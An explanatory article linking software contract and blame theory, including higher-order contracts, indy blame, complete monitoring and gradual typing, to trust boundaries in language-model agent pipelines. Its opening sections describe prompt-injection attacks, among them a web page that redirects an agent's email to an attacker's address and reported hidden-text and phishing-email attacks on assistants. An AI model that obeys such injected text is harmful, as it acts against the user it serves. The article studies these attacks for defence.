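# Assigning Blame at Trust Boundaries in AI Agent Pipelines

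## What are trust boundaries, contracts and blame?

In programming, a contract is a checkable statement of what two components must supply to each other across the boundary between them. A contract system checks these conditions while the program runs and, when a check fails, reports which component broke the contract. Programmers call this result blame, but unlike in ordinary speech, the word implies no moral or legal judgment.

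AI agents built on language models also pass values between components. Most of these values are text, such as web pages, emails, search results and messages from one model to another. Some of that text comes from strangers and can steer what the agent does. Security researchers have started to use the vocabulary of contracts for this problem, but it is less clear how much of the technical machinery of contracts carries over.

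### Agent pipelines and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs ordinary software to send an email or fetch a page. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that describes the tool's arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, called a tool call, with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The developer's program (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) extracts the arguments, runs the operation and returns the output to the model along with the conversation so far. The model may then make another call, and this repeats until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

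The model's output can affect the world only through conventional code that acts on it, and a programmer can put a check in that code.

An agent pipeline is a program in which one or more language models read inputs, call tools and pass results to one another. Some pipelines follow a fixed order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes prompt chaining, where each model call works on the output of the one before, and also a looser design where a central model splits up the task as it goes, hands the pieces to worker models and combines what they return. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, treat a pipeline as a chain of functions. If a₁ to aₙ are the agents and τ is the task, the output is

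y = (aₙ ∘ … ∘ a₂ ∘ a₁)(τ),

which means that a₁ works on the task, a₂ works on what a₁ produced, and so on to the end. Real pipelines branch, but the formula already shows the weakness. Whatever a₁ lets in can reach every agent after it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software has faced a version of this problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the typed text separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to keep the two apart. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions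 from data.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the model's computation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If p tells the model to fix the problem in a bug report and d is the report, anyone who can file a report can add a sentence to d that reads just like part of p.

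Developers mark the join between instructions and data with delimiters, role labels and plain-language warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it maps instructions and data into the same vector space, as current models do, and lacks an enforced separation between the two. The proof leaves room for other architectures and for checks outside the model. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tries a different architecture on two small models, with the system prompt, the user's input and the model's response in separate streams. The separated versions resisted prompt injection better than single-stream versions trained on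 the same material, though still without a guarantee of preventing it.

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it appears in material the model should only read. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, says that such content "lacks the authority to issue those instructions". Instruction authority is the standing of a piece of text to decide what an agent does. A user's request has this authority, but a retrieved web page does not by default.

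An instruction's authority depends on who gives it, not on how it is worded. "Send it to the other address" is an order when the user types it, but on a web page it is only part of the page's content. Users can also authorise an agent to follow instructions written by someone else. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe as having authorised the steps in that recipe, but nothing beyond its scope. A filter that deleted every command from every web page would therefore break legitimate tasks, and it would still miss attacks that aren't phrased as commands.

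Such attacks are already in circulation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), published three months later, describes emails found by the security company Barracuda that were written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that took the form of a work email about restructuring. The email falsely states that the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and nothing in the stream contradicts the claim. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

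### The running example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, use nearly the same case. Four components take part:

- a planner, which is a language model that reads the user's request and chooses the steps;
- a browser tool, ordinary software that fetches pages;
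- a summarising agent, a second language model;
- a mail tool, ordinary software that takes a recipient and a body and sends the message from the user's account.

The page's author has added a sentence asking for the mail to go to another address, one that the author controls.

The planner calls the browser tool, which fetches the page. The page's text goes to the summarising agent with an instruction to summarise it. The summary comes back to the planner, which then calls the mail tool. Along the way, the added sentence, or something derived from it, crosses four trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where a value passes from a less trusted component or source to a more trusted one.

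| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to browser tool | The full text of the page | A stranger's text enters the pipeline |
| Browser tool to summarising agent | The same text, as a tool result | The added sentence joins the stream that holds the instruction to summarise |
| Summarising agent to planner | The summary | Text derived from the page reaches the component that chooses actions |
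| Planner to mail tool | A recipient and a body | Text becomes an action on the user's account |

The user's request also passes into the planner, but it arrives with the user's authority, so nothing gains trust there. Others identify more trust boundaries. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks seven in its minimal model of an agent system, which includes memory and the host computer, both absent from the mail example.

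The mail can go to the wrong address even if no component obviously malfunctions. The summarising agent might obey the added sentence, but it might also accurately note that the page asks for summaries to go to a certain address. The planner can then mistake that note for a correction to the task. Passing through a long chain of agents does not seem to remove such text. When Bappy and colleagues planted instructions in the retrieved material of a ten-agent pipeline, the planted content passed through four to six handoffs before it reached any stage that could have intervened.

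The resulting tool call also looks ordinary, with a valid address and a reasonable summary. Fan and colleagues point out that the task requires the page to determine the body of the email, but the page should not influence the recipient. They call the recipient an authority-bearing argument, meaning a tool argument that determines where an action goes or what it is. Commands and file paths are other examples. Blocking every call that contains anything from the page would stop the attack, but it would also stop the user's task. This problem has led to interest in defences that track provenance, the record of which sources contributed to a value.

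### Preconditions, postconditions and blame

Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract and built it into the programming language Eiffel. Meyer (1992) explains the idea in *Applying "Design by Contract"* with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and a courier who receives an oversized package owes the client nothing.

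In software the client is the code that calls a routine and the supplier is the routine. A precondition states what the caller must ensure before the call. A postcondition states what the routine must ensure by the time it returns. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, give about the smallest example possible:

f : int[> 9] → int[0, 99]

Suppose a contract requires that a function f receive an integer above 9 and return an integer from 0 to 99. A contract system checks the argument when f receives it and the result when f returns it. If a caller passes 4, the first check fails and the system blames the caller. If the caller passes 12 and f returns 150, the second check fails and the system blames f. The system gives each party a name in advance, called a blame label, and prints the blamed party's label when a check fails.

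A contract covers only the conditions written into it. If f returns 40 when the right answer is 41, both checks still pass. Findler and Felleisen then addressed the harder case where the value crossing the boundary is itself a function, so nobody can check it immediately.

Anthropic already describes tool use as a contract between the application and the model, covering the available operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs. A schema of that kind would require the mail tool's recipient to be text, perhaps formatted as an email address, so it would allow both the colleague's address and the attacker's.

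Meyer's version also fits agents awkwardly when input comes from an attacker. According to the 2001 Eiffel tutorial, contracts govern the relationship between two software modules, and erroneous input from a human user calls for ordinary tests instead. A violated contract signals a bug, and a finished program should have none. The tutorial therefore describes switching the checks off at release, or keeping only the preconditions, as usually appropriate. But an attacker who writes a hostile web page has agreed to no contract and has no bug to fix, and attacks also come after release, when the checks would need to be on. Meyer's idea still applies unchanged to contracts between the planner, the summarising agent and the two tools, because all four are modules in his sense, with developers who can repair them.

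### Stopping a value and naming its supplier

A contract system stops a bad value and identifies who supplied it. With f, one check does both, because only the caller could have supplied the 4.

In the mail example, if the mail tool has the precondition that the recipient must be the address the user specified, comparing two strings is enough to stop the misdirected email, however the page's request was phrased. (A precondition that the page contain no instructions would be far harder to check. OpenAI likens detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie.) When the comparison fails, the planner is to blame under Meyer's rule because it made the call. That is correct for this contract, but an engineer looking for something to repair may learn little from it, because the planner took the address from the summary and the summarising agent took it from the page.

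If the summarising agent also had a contract, with a postcondition that summaries contain no email addresses, the same attack would fail one boundary earlier and the system would blame the summarising agent. Which component gets blamed therefore depends on which contracts exist. Someone can also identify a supplier without stopping anything, for example by finding in a log, an hour after the email went out, that the address came from the page.

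Two questions remain for agent pipelines. The first is whether checks at boundaries like these four can prevent text on a web page from determining the email's recipient while still allowing the page's content into the summary. The second is whether the system can blame the right party when a check fails or the email has already been sent. The string comparison at the mail tool handles the first problem well but the second rather poorly.

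## How does a contract system decide which component to blame?

A contract system can check a number as soon as it arrives, and only one party could have supplied it. Functions are harder to check. Many programming languages let one function take another as an argument and call it later, so a contract on that argument has to cover calls that haven't happened yet.

A higher-order function takes or returns another function, and a higher-order contract is a contract on such a function. In 2002 Findler and Felleisen showed how to check higher-order contracts and how to decide which component to blame when one fails. Racket, the successor to the Scheme system they worked on, still assigns blame their way. Researchers later found a mistake in how the 2002 paper handled one type of contract, and their attempts to repair it led to a precise definition of correct blame.

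### Waiting for a plain value

The paper's main example is a function g with this contract:

g : (int[> 9] → int[0, 99]) → int[0, 99]

The part in parentheses describes g's argument, a function the paper calls proc. g may call proc only with integers above 9, and both proc and g must return an integer from 0 to 99.

When a caller passes proc to g, the contract system can't determine whether proc will meet its part of the contract. No algorithm can determine this for every function by reading its code, and trying a few inputs doesn't show it either. Findler and Felleisen list functions that a caller might reasonably pass, including one that reads its results from a file and one that returns 50 or 5000 depending on the state of the rest of the program. Watching only the calls in g's own code could miss other calls to proc, because g might pass proc to another function or store it for later.

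So the system waits until proc is called. It wraps proc in a new function that forwards each call to proc but tests the argument on the way in and the result on the way out. g receives this wrapper instead of proc, and the wrapper stays on proc wherever g passes it. Each test then applies to a plain value, such as a number, which the system can check immediately. A value that fails also shows exactly how a component broke the contract.

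The method detects only violations that occur in a particular run. If proc would return 5000 for an input that g never passes to it, no check fails.

Waiting also means an error can appear far from its cause. In one of the paper's examples, a function called *save* stores another function, and a function called *use* runs it later. If the stored function returns a bad result, the check fails during a call to *use*, perhaps long after the call to *save*. The system therefore has to keep the contract and the names of its parties with the stored function. To make the error understandable, it also has to report where the programmer established the contract and where the check failed.

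DrScheme's developers met this situation in their own programming environment. Plug-ins could add panels to the preferences window by registering a function that builds the panel, but DrScheme called those functions only when the user opened the window. Without higher-order contracts, a programmer would have had to find every place that calls a registered function, some of which may be in other people's code, and write the check there by hand.

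In the mail example, all four trust boundaries carry text, so a check can run when the text arrives. Delayed checking would matter if the planner gave the summarising agent a function to call, such as a lookup tool restricted to one website, because the planner's side could not know at handover which sites the agent would ask for.

### The even-odd rule

For a simple function, the contract system blames the caller for a bad argument and the function for a bad result. That rule isn't enough for g, because g is not only called but also calls proc, passing it numbers and getting numbers back.

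Findler and Felleisen assign blame to whichever party supplied the bad value. To find that party, they look at each simple condition in the contract and count how many arrows it stands to the left of. If the count is even (zero included), the function that carries the contract is responsible for the condition. If the count is odd, its caller is responsible. For g this gives:

| Condition | Arrows it stands to the left of | Responsible party |
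|---|---|---|
| proc's argument is above 9 | 2 | g |
| proc's result is from 0 to 99 | 1 | g's caller |
| g's result is from 0 to 99 | 0 | g |

If g calls proc with 0, the condition that proc's argument be above 9 fails. The system correctly blames g, because g supplied the 0, even though proc came from outside.

Now suppose g calls proc with 10, which the contract allows, and proc returns −10. The condition on proc's result fails, and the system blames g's caller, which supplied proc. Even if the caller got proc from a third component, this contract makes the caller responsible for it. To shift the blame further back, the caller would need its own contract with that component, just as the planner would need one with the summarising agent.

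The central insight, as Greenberg describes it in *Space-Efficient Latent Contracts* (2016), is that there are still only two parties to blame, however many functions a program passes around. Each contract has a party on either side, and one of them is responsible for each condition in it.

The rule can also make the function that receives an argument responsible for meeting a condition. For example, DrScheme had a function that took code from an extension and ran it on the user's thread (a thread is a sequence of steps that a program runs alongside others). The function's contract required the current thread to be the user's thread whenever the extension's code ran. Because that condition is to the left of two arrows in the contract, DrScheme's function had to satisfy it, and extension authors could rely on it.

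The component that detects a failure may not be either party to the contract. Dimoulas, New and colleagues explain in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Contracts Be Misunderstood* that the parties are the parts of the program that the contract bound when a programmer attached it. If *use* runs a bad function that came in through *save*, debugging should start at the *save* boundary.

### Swapping the labels

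Counting arrows is convenient for a person reading a contract. A running system gets the same answer by swapping two labels. In 2011, Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, in *Correct Blame for Contracts*, gave a compact notation for this. With the labels set in angle brackets, a contract check looks like this:

mon⟨k, l, j⟩(κ, e)

Here mon is short for monitor, κ is the contract, and e is the expression whose value the system should check. The label k names what the paper calls the server, the component that supplies the value. The label l names the client, the surrounding code that uses the value, and j names the contract itself.

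If κ is a simple test on a plain value, the system runs the test. A value that passes continues on its way, and a value that fails stops the program with an error naming k, the first label. If κ is a function contract κ₁ → κ₂ and the value is a function v, the system builds a wrapper:

mon⟨k, l, j⟩(κ₁ → κ₂, v) ⟶ λx. mon⟨k, l, j⟩(κ₂, v(mon⟨l, k, j⟩(κ₁, x)))

The notation λx means "a function that takes x and returns what follows". The right-hand side is easiest to read from the inside out. The wrapper first monitors its argument x under κ₁, with k and l swapped because the client supplies the argument. It then runs v on the monitored argument and monitors the result under κ₂, with the labels in their original order because the server supplies the result.

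To see how this reproduces the even-odd rule, let *main* be the label of the code that calls g. The monitor on g starts with the labels ⟨g, main⟩ (we omit the contract's label for now).

1. *main* passes proc to g. proc is an argument, so the labels swap, and proc gets a wrapper with ⟨main, g⟩.
2. g calls proc with 0. The 0 is an argument to a wrapped function, so the labels swap again to ⟨g, main⟩. The test fails and the error names g.
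3. If g passes 10 instead, that test succeeds and proc returns −10. Results keep the order of the wrapper they come from, which is ⟨main, g⟩. The test fails and the error names *main*.

Each step to the left of an arrow swaps the labels once, so an even number of steps restores the original order.

Wrappers can make a program use more memory. Greenberg considers two functions that determine whether a number is odd or even by calling each other with smaller and smaller numbers. Normally each call replaces the one before, so memory use stays constant. With a contract on one of the functions, each call to it leaves behind a check on a result that hasn't arrived yet, and these pending checks pile up.

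A system can avoid much of this by merging redundant checks. *Contract System Metatheories à la Carte* (You, Dimoulas and Findler, 2025) proves that one such scheme runs at most k · |K| tests, where k is the number of times the contract system intervenes during a run and |K| is the number of different simple tests in the program. The paper also proves that the merged checks report the same errors as the ordinary ones, provided the program avoids a troublesome kind of recursive contract.

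### When the contract is at fault

The 2002 paper also introduced dependent contracts, where the condition on a function's result can mention its argument. For example, a contract for a square root function might require that the result, when squared, be within 0.01 of the argument. This is easy to check when the argument is a number. When the argument is a function, the contract may have to call it to test it, and the contract's own code can then contain mistakes.

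*Correct Blame for Contracts* opens with a realistic case in which a function takes another function f and returns an approximation of f's derivative. The contract estimates the slope of f at random points and compares it with the returned derivative. f accepts only real numbers, but the random number generator might produce a complex one, in which case the contract calls f with an argument that f's own contract forbids. Neither the client, which only supplied f, nor the server, which only returned a derivative, made that call.

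The paper then reduces the problem to a few symbols. The server is a function that takes f and returns f(42). The client passes it the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The contract has two parts:

- f takes positive numbers and returns positive numbers;
- when the server returns its result, f(0) must be greater than −1.

The server calls f with 42, which is positive, and gets 42 back, so both components have kept to the contract. But to test the second part, the contract calls f with 0, which is not positive. What should happen depends on how the system treats f when the contract's own code calls it. The paper compares three rules for this, called lax, picky and indy.

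| Rule | Wrapper on f inside the contract's code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | None | The program returns 42 |
| Picky | ⟨client, server, contract⟩ | Error that blames the server |
| Indy | ⟨client, contract, contract⟩ | Error that blames the contract |

Findler and Felleisen's original rule was lax, which treats contracts as trusted code on the assumption that both parties checked the contract before agreeing to it. This does no harm in the small example, because the identity function works on 0. In the derivative example, an f that can't handle complex numbers might crash unpredictably, without a contract error to identify the cause.

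Blume and McAllester proposed the picky rule in 2006. It treats contracts as code that may contain bugs, so it keeps f in its wrapper even inside the contract. But it reuses the wrapper meant for the server, which has the server's label in the position of f's user. When the contract calls f with 0, the labels swap, which moves the server's label to the front, and the error names the server. In a second example, where the server supplies a function for the client to use, the picky rule blames the client for the same kind of mistake by the contract.

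The indy rule (short for independent) changes a single label. It puts the contract's own label in the position of f's user, so a bad call from the contract's code produces an error that names the contract. Picky and indy stop the same programs with an error and differ only in which component they blame, but an error that wrongly names the server will lead a programmer to search the server's code for a bug that isn't there.

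A contract can carry its own label without being a separate module. In Racket, the module that exports a function often contains the contract too, and the system can then use that module's name for both. Blaming the server is correct in that case, because its programmer wrote the faulty condition. The picky rule also blames the server in the first example, but only by coincidence. In the second example, it blames the client even if the contract belongs to the server.

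Racket's developers added the indy rule but kept the lax one available. The 2011 paper describes lax checking as an option for confident programmers, but You et al. call the 2002 treatment of dependent contracts incorrect.

### A test for correct blame

These examples suggest that picky blame is wrong, but examples can't show that another system is right. The 2011 paper therefore proposes judging a contract system by whether it blames a party only if that party controlled the flow of the failing value into the check.

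The test judges a system's blame labels, so it can't rely on those labels alone. The authors therefore add ownership annotations to their mathematical model as a separate record of who controlled each value. A value's first owner is the component that created it. When another component passes the value on, the model adds that component's label, building a history of where the value has been. The authors note that this can be viewed as a form of provenance. In the 2011 model, the annotations don't affect what the program computes.

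The second ingredient is a list of obligations attached to each simple test in a contract. The list names the parties responsible for satisfying that test, who are determined in the same way as under the even-odd rule. With indy checking, the list can include the contract itself.

The formal definition combines the two. Take any program whose annotations match its component boundaries at the start, and consider any moment when the system is about to run a simple test on a value v, in a monitor whose first label is k. The system is blame correct if, at every such moment:

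- the most recent owner of v is k, and
- k is on the test's list of obligations.

An error from this test would name k. The conditions ensure that k controlled the value and was responsible for the condition that failed.

The paper proves that lax and indy checking both meet the definition and that picky checking does not. The proof against picky checking uses a contract that receives one function from the client and one from the server. The contract's code calls one function with 1 and the other with 0. Whoever owns the contract owns both numbers, but picky checking monitors one number under the client's name and the other under the server's. The owner can't be both the client and the server, so at least one label is wrong.

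Obligations are also useful outside the proof. A tool from the same work uses them to colour the text of a contract in Racket's programming environment before the program runs. In the view for a given module, red marks what the module must ensure, green marks what it may assume, and yellow marks parts that are both.

However, a component can control a value without being at fault for it. In the mail example, the planner controlled the attacker's address when it called the mail tool, so blaming the planner fits the intent of the definition, regardless of where the address came from. The proof also does not show that blame helps people find bugs, which has to be tested with experiments.

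### Complete monitoring

A contract system that checks nothing would pass the 2011 test, because it never blames the wrong party. Lax checking, which leaves some values unguarded, also passes. Dimoulas, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen pointed out this weakness in *Complete Monitors for Behavioral Contracts* (2012) and proposed a stronger requirement called complete monitoring. Under it, a contract system must assign blame correctly and control every channel through which values pass between components.

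Stating this precisely requires a new model in which ownership, previously only a record, can stop the program. A component may operate on a value only if it is the value's sole owner. A value from another component can legitimately enter in two ways. A plain value, such as a number, must pass its contract check, after which the receiving component becomes its owner. A function stays in a wrapper that monitors every call. If a component tries to use a value that entered by any other route, the model has no rule for the next step and the computation gets stuck.

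A contract system is a complete monitor if this never happens. Every program that starts with properly marked boundaries must do one of three things:

- finish with a value;
- run forever;
- stop with a contract error that blames a party which owned the failing value and was responsible for the condition.

Indy checking meets this definition, but lax and picky checking do not. Lax checking fails because it lets the contract's code call another component's function without a wrapper. Picky checking adds a wrapper but gives it the wrong labels. The two-function contract from the earlier proof is a counterexample to both.

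The definition also helps when designers add new features to a language. The 2012 paper uses the example of a memory cell that two components can both read and change. Either component might put a bad value in the cell, so both are responsible for its contents. The system monitors values read from the cell with the labels in their usual order, but swaps the labels for values written to it because those values flow in the opposite direction. With these rules, indy checking is still a complete monitor.

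In practice, complete monitoring narrows down which components might be to blame. *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types* (Greenman, 2019) applies the property to languages that mix type-checked and unchecked code. If the system checks every crossing, each failure has an explanation that involves two parties. When a value passes through N unchecked crossings before a failure, as many as 2N parties might be to blame. The 2012 paper had already used complete monitoring to prove that contracts derived from types never blame the typed side of such a program.

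The guarantee has limits, as the 2012 paper acknowledges. A complete monitor attaches some contract to every value that crosses a boundary, but that contract may accept anything. The definition also doesn't require the system to choose the proper part of a contract for each value or to run the tests. The paper argues that language designers can confirm both points by inspection.

Programmers can also leave gaps in a contract's coverage. *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Contracts Be Misunderstood* describes a Racket module that exports the same function under two names, with a contract on only one of them. Code that uses the other name can call the function unchecked. Racket attaches a contract to a name, so protecting a function requires a contract on every name that other modules can use to reach it.

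Even the settled parts of the theory have needed correction. You and colleagues split complete monitoring into three conditions and proved each one separately, using a proof checker called Agda:

- the blame labels agree with the obligations in the contract;
- every value has a single owner;
- the blame labels agree with the owners.

The first condition caused problems for recursive contracts, which refer to themselves. Suppose a contract requires a function to return an even number and to take an argument that satisfies the same contract. The server is responsible for the function's result. The argument is also a function that must return an even number, but the client supplies it, so the client is responsible for that result. No single label on the contract text can be right, because the same text is the server's obligation in one place and the client's in another.

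The proofs therefore exclude contracts that refer to themselves in a position where the parties have changed sides. You's work on the problem also uncovered a bug in Racket's contract system, which its developers have since fixed.

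## What is checked when typed code meets untyped code?

In the examples so far, programmers wrote each contract by hand, but a programming language can also derive contracts from types. A type describes the kind of value an expression produces, such as an integer, a string, or a function from integers to integers. In some languages, a type checker checks the code before it runs and rejects any that doesn't fit its types. Python, JavaScript and Racket don't require this check, so a mistake such as adding 1 to a list may appear only when the program runs.

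Gradual typing lets typed and untyped code run together, with checks where they meet. Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha introduced the idea in 2006. It suits teams that have a large untyped program and want to add types one module at a time. Many gradual languages have a dynamic type, often written Dyn, for values the type checker has no information about. Nsofor and Greenman (2025) write in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* that this type greatly weakens the type system but makes types easier to adopt.

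Suppose a typed function adds 1 to an argument declared as an integer. The type checker can confirm that all typed callers pass integers, but it has not analysed the untyped callers, and one of them might pass the value *true*. To enforce the declaration for those callers, the language has to test the argument during the call. Similarly, when typed code calls an untyped function and expects an integer back, the language has to test the result. An agent pipeline has a similar problem, because ordinary code has to act on text that comes with no guarantees.

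### Casts and two kinds of blame

Wadler and Findler (2009), in *Well-typed programs can’t be blamed*, built these tests into a small formal language called the blame calculus. Its main device is the cast, which converts a value from one type to another and tests it where necessary. With the label set inside the brackets, a cast looks like this:

⟨T ⇐ S, p⟩ s

Here s is an expression, S is its type, T is the type that the surrounding code requires, and p is a blame label. Every label p has a complement p̄, whose complement is p. If s doesn't fit the type T, the program stops and blames p, which is positive blame. If the surrounding code misuses the value, the program blames p̄, which is negative blame. The labels p and p̄ correspond to the server and client labels in a contract check.

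Negative blame arises only with functions, which receive arguments from the surrounding code. Suppose a program casts a function v from type S → T to type S′ → T′ and then calls it with w. The cast splits in two:

(⟨S′ → T′ ⇐ S → T, p⟩ v) w ⟶ ⟨T′ ⇐ T, p⟩ (v (⟨S ⇐ S′, p̄⟩ w))

This is the familiar wrapper around a function, with p̄ on the argument instead of swapped labels. Two examples show how it assigns blame:

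- An untyped function tests whether a number is above 0. The program casts the function from Dyn to Int → Int, and typed code calls it with 2. The function returns *true*, which is not an integer, so the cast on the result fails and blames p, the untyped function.
- A typed function adds 1 to an integer. The program casts the function from Int → Int to Dyn, and untyped code calls it with *true*. The cast on the argument fails and blames p̄, the untyped caller.

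The blame falls on the untyped side both times, and the blame theorem establishes that this always happens.

### The blame theorem

The theorem compares types by precision. Int → Int is more precise than Dyn, which allows any value. Types can also carry conditions. For example, Nat is the type of integers that are at least 0, so Nat → Nat is more precise than Int → Int.

Wadler (2015), in *A complement to blame*, gives a clear statement of the theorem. Take a well-typed program that contains a cast from type A to type B with the label p, where neither p nor p̄ appears anywhere else. Then:

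- if A is more precise than B, the program never stops with blame p;
- if B is more precise than A, the program never stops with blame p̄.

In other words, the more precisely typed side of a cast never gets the blame. The untyped parts don't prevent a program from counting as well-typed, because the calculus gives every untyped expression the type Dyn. (The slogan "well-typed programs can't be blamed" is therefore a little loose. Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2021), in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types*, replace "programs" with "components", since a program has many components and blame helps to find a faulty one.)

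The proof relies on two relations between types. A is a positive subtype of B, written A <:⁺ B, when a cast from A to B can't cause positive blame. A is a negative subtype of B, written A <:⁻ B, when such a cast can't cause negative blame. Wadler and Findler define both relations by rules, including these:

- A <:⁺ Dyn for every type A;
- Dyn <:⁻ B for every type B;
- S → T <:⁺ S′ → T′ if S′ <:⁻ S and T <:⁺ T′;
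- S → T <:⁻ S′ → T′ if S′ <:⁺ S and T <:⁻ T′.

They then prove that A is more precise than B exactly when A <:⁺ B and B <:⁻ A. The remaining step is to show that the rules work as intended, for example that a cast from A to B can't cause positive blame when A <:⁺ B.

They call a program safe for p if every cast labelled p satisfies the positive relation, every cast labelled p̄ satisfies the negative relation, and any condition the program is already testing under the label p holds.

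1. Running a safe program for one step leaves it safe. The interesting case is a call to a cast function, where one cast becomes two. If the original cast has the label p, then S → T <:⁺ S′ → T′. By the third rule, S′ <:⁻ S, which is what the new argument cast needs for its label p̄, and T <:⁺ T′, which is what the new result cast needs for its label p.
2. A safe program can't blame p in its next step. A cast labelled p fails only if it takes a Dyn value to a type that the value doesn't fit, or if it tests a condition that turns out to be false. In a safe program, a cast from Dyn with the label p can only lead to Dyn, which always succeeds. A cast to a type with a condition counts as safe only if every value from the source type already meets the condition.

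Repeating the two steps covers a run of any length. Earlier researchers had proved similar results for mixing typed and untyped code, but with much more complex proof techniques.

Wadler reports that some reviewers called the lemma connecting precision to the two relations "unsurprising". He also reports that Michael Greenberg considers blame safety a trivial property of the notation once casts are translated in a certain way. Wadler agrees the result may seem obvious but argues that stating and proving such results helps researchers design sound languages.

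### When the type is wrong

The theorem doesn't protect all type-checked code from blame. For example, a program might cast a function of type Int → Int to Nat → Nat. If the function subtracts 2 from its argument and the program calls it with 1, it returns −1 and gets the blame. The function passed the type checker, but its type guarantees only an integer result, and the cast requires a natural number.

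The theorem also assumes that the declared type is correct. The 2019 paper *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types*, by Greenman, Felleisen and Dimoulas, gives a simplified version of a real case from Typed Racket, a typed version of Racket. Racket's untyped net/url library has a function that opens a web connection by calling a function the user supplies. A typed adapter module declares that the library will pass the user's function a string, but the library passes it a structured URL value. An untyped client imports the library through the adapter and supplies a function that expects a string, as the declared type specifies.

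Typed Racket detects the mismatch when the library calls the client's function, and reports that the library broke its contract. But the library is working as it always has, and the mistake is in the adapter's type. The blame theorem rules out blaming the typed side, so blame can't lead the programmer to the adapter. Typed Racket's error message therefore ends with "assuming the contract is correct", a reminder that the type may be wrong.

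Even with correct types, the blamed component may not contain the mistake. In one of Wadler and Findler's examples, an untyped function h takes a function and applies it twice, starting from a value x that another untyped line sets to *true*. When h receives a typed function that adds 1, the program fails and h is blamed, because it passed *true* to a function that expects an integer. A programmer would more likely want to fix the line that sets x. The theorem correctly places the failure on the untyped side of the cast, but that side may contain thousands of lines of code.

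The theorem covers only failures that a cast detects. Where a language skips a check, it assigns no blame.

### One program, three ways to run it

Language designers have three main ways to treat types once a program runs.

- **Natural**, the approach of Typed Racket, checks values in full when they cross between typed and untyped code. It puts functions in wrappers and tracks who is responsible for each check.
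- **Transient**, the approach of a research version of Python called Reticulated, uses no wrappers. Typed code checks the arguments it receives and the results of the calls it makes, but only their outermost shape.
- **Erasure** uses types only before the program runs. The compiler checks them and then discards them.

Full and shallow checks can treat the same pair of values differently. *Typed–Untyped Interactions* (Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen, 2023) gives an example in which typed code expects a pair of integers and adds 1 to the first, but untyped code supplies ("A", 2). Typed Racket uses a full check and rejects the pair at the boundary. Reticulated uses a shallow check, which accepts any pair, so it reports an error only when the typed code takes out "A" and needs an integer. If the typed code had used only the second element, Reticulated would have reported no error.

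Lazarek and colleagues compare all three approaches on a longer example. An untyped library, pack-lib, has a function, pack, that packages data as named values. According to its documentation, pack returns an association list (a list of name–value pairs). It actually returns a hash table, a different structure for the same purpose.

Two typed modules import pack and repeat the documentation's claim as a type. One, typed-pack-lib, passes the function on unchanged under the name typed-pack. The other, crypto-pack-lib, exports a new function, crypto-pack, which encrypts the data and then calls pack. An untyped client uses both. It defines public-data by calling typed-pack and secret-data by calling crypto-pack. Taken one at a time, the two definitions have these results:

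| Approach | public-data | secret-data |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Error that blames the boundary between pack-lib and typed-pack-lib | Error that blames the boundary between pack-lib and crypto-pack-lib |
| Transient | No error | Error that blames both boundaries |
| Erasure | No error until the client reads the result as a list | No error until the client reads the result as a list |

Natural wraps pack when it enters each typed module. In either call, pack returns a hash table, which the wrapper checks against the declared list type. The error message identifies the one boundary that the call went through.

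Transient doesn't detect the first call because it happens in the untyped client, where the compiler adds no checks. typed-pack is just the original function under another name. The second call reaches pack from inside crypto-pack, which is typed, so the system checks the result and finds that it isn't a list.

To assign blame, Transient keeps a map from each value to the boundaries it has crossed. The function pack has crossed into both typed modules, so the error lists both boundaries, even though typed-pack-lib took no part in the failed call. The extra entry does little harm here because pack-lib, which contains the bug, is the source at both boundaries.

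Under Erasure, both calls succeed and the program continues with the hash table. If the client later tries to read list elements from it, Racket's built-in safety checks stop the program and report an error at a line in the client. But the client only relied on the declared type, so the programmer has to work back to pack-lib using the stack trace, a list of the calls in progress when the error occurred.

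### Which approaches check every crossing

Most research on gradual typing before 2019 was about whether a language was type sound, which roughly means that typed code never operates on a value of the wrong type. Natural and Transient both have soundness theorems, although Transient's covers only the outermost shape of values. Soundness guarantees little about public-data because the client that receives it is untyped, so a sound language may or may not report the mismatch.

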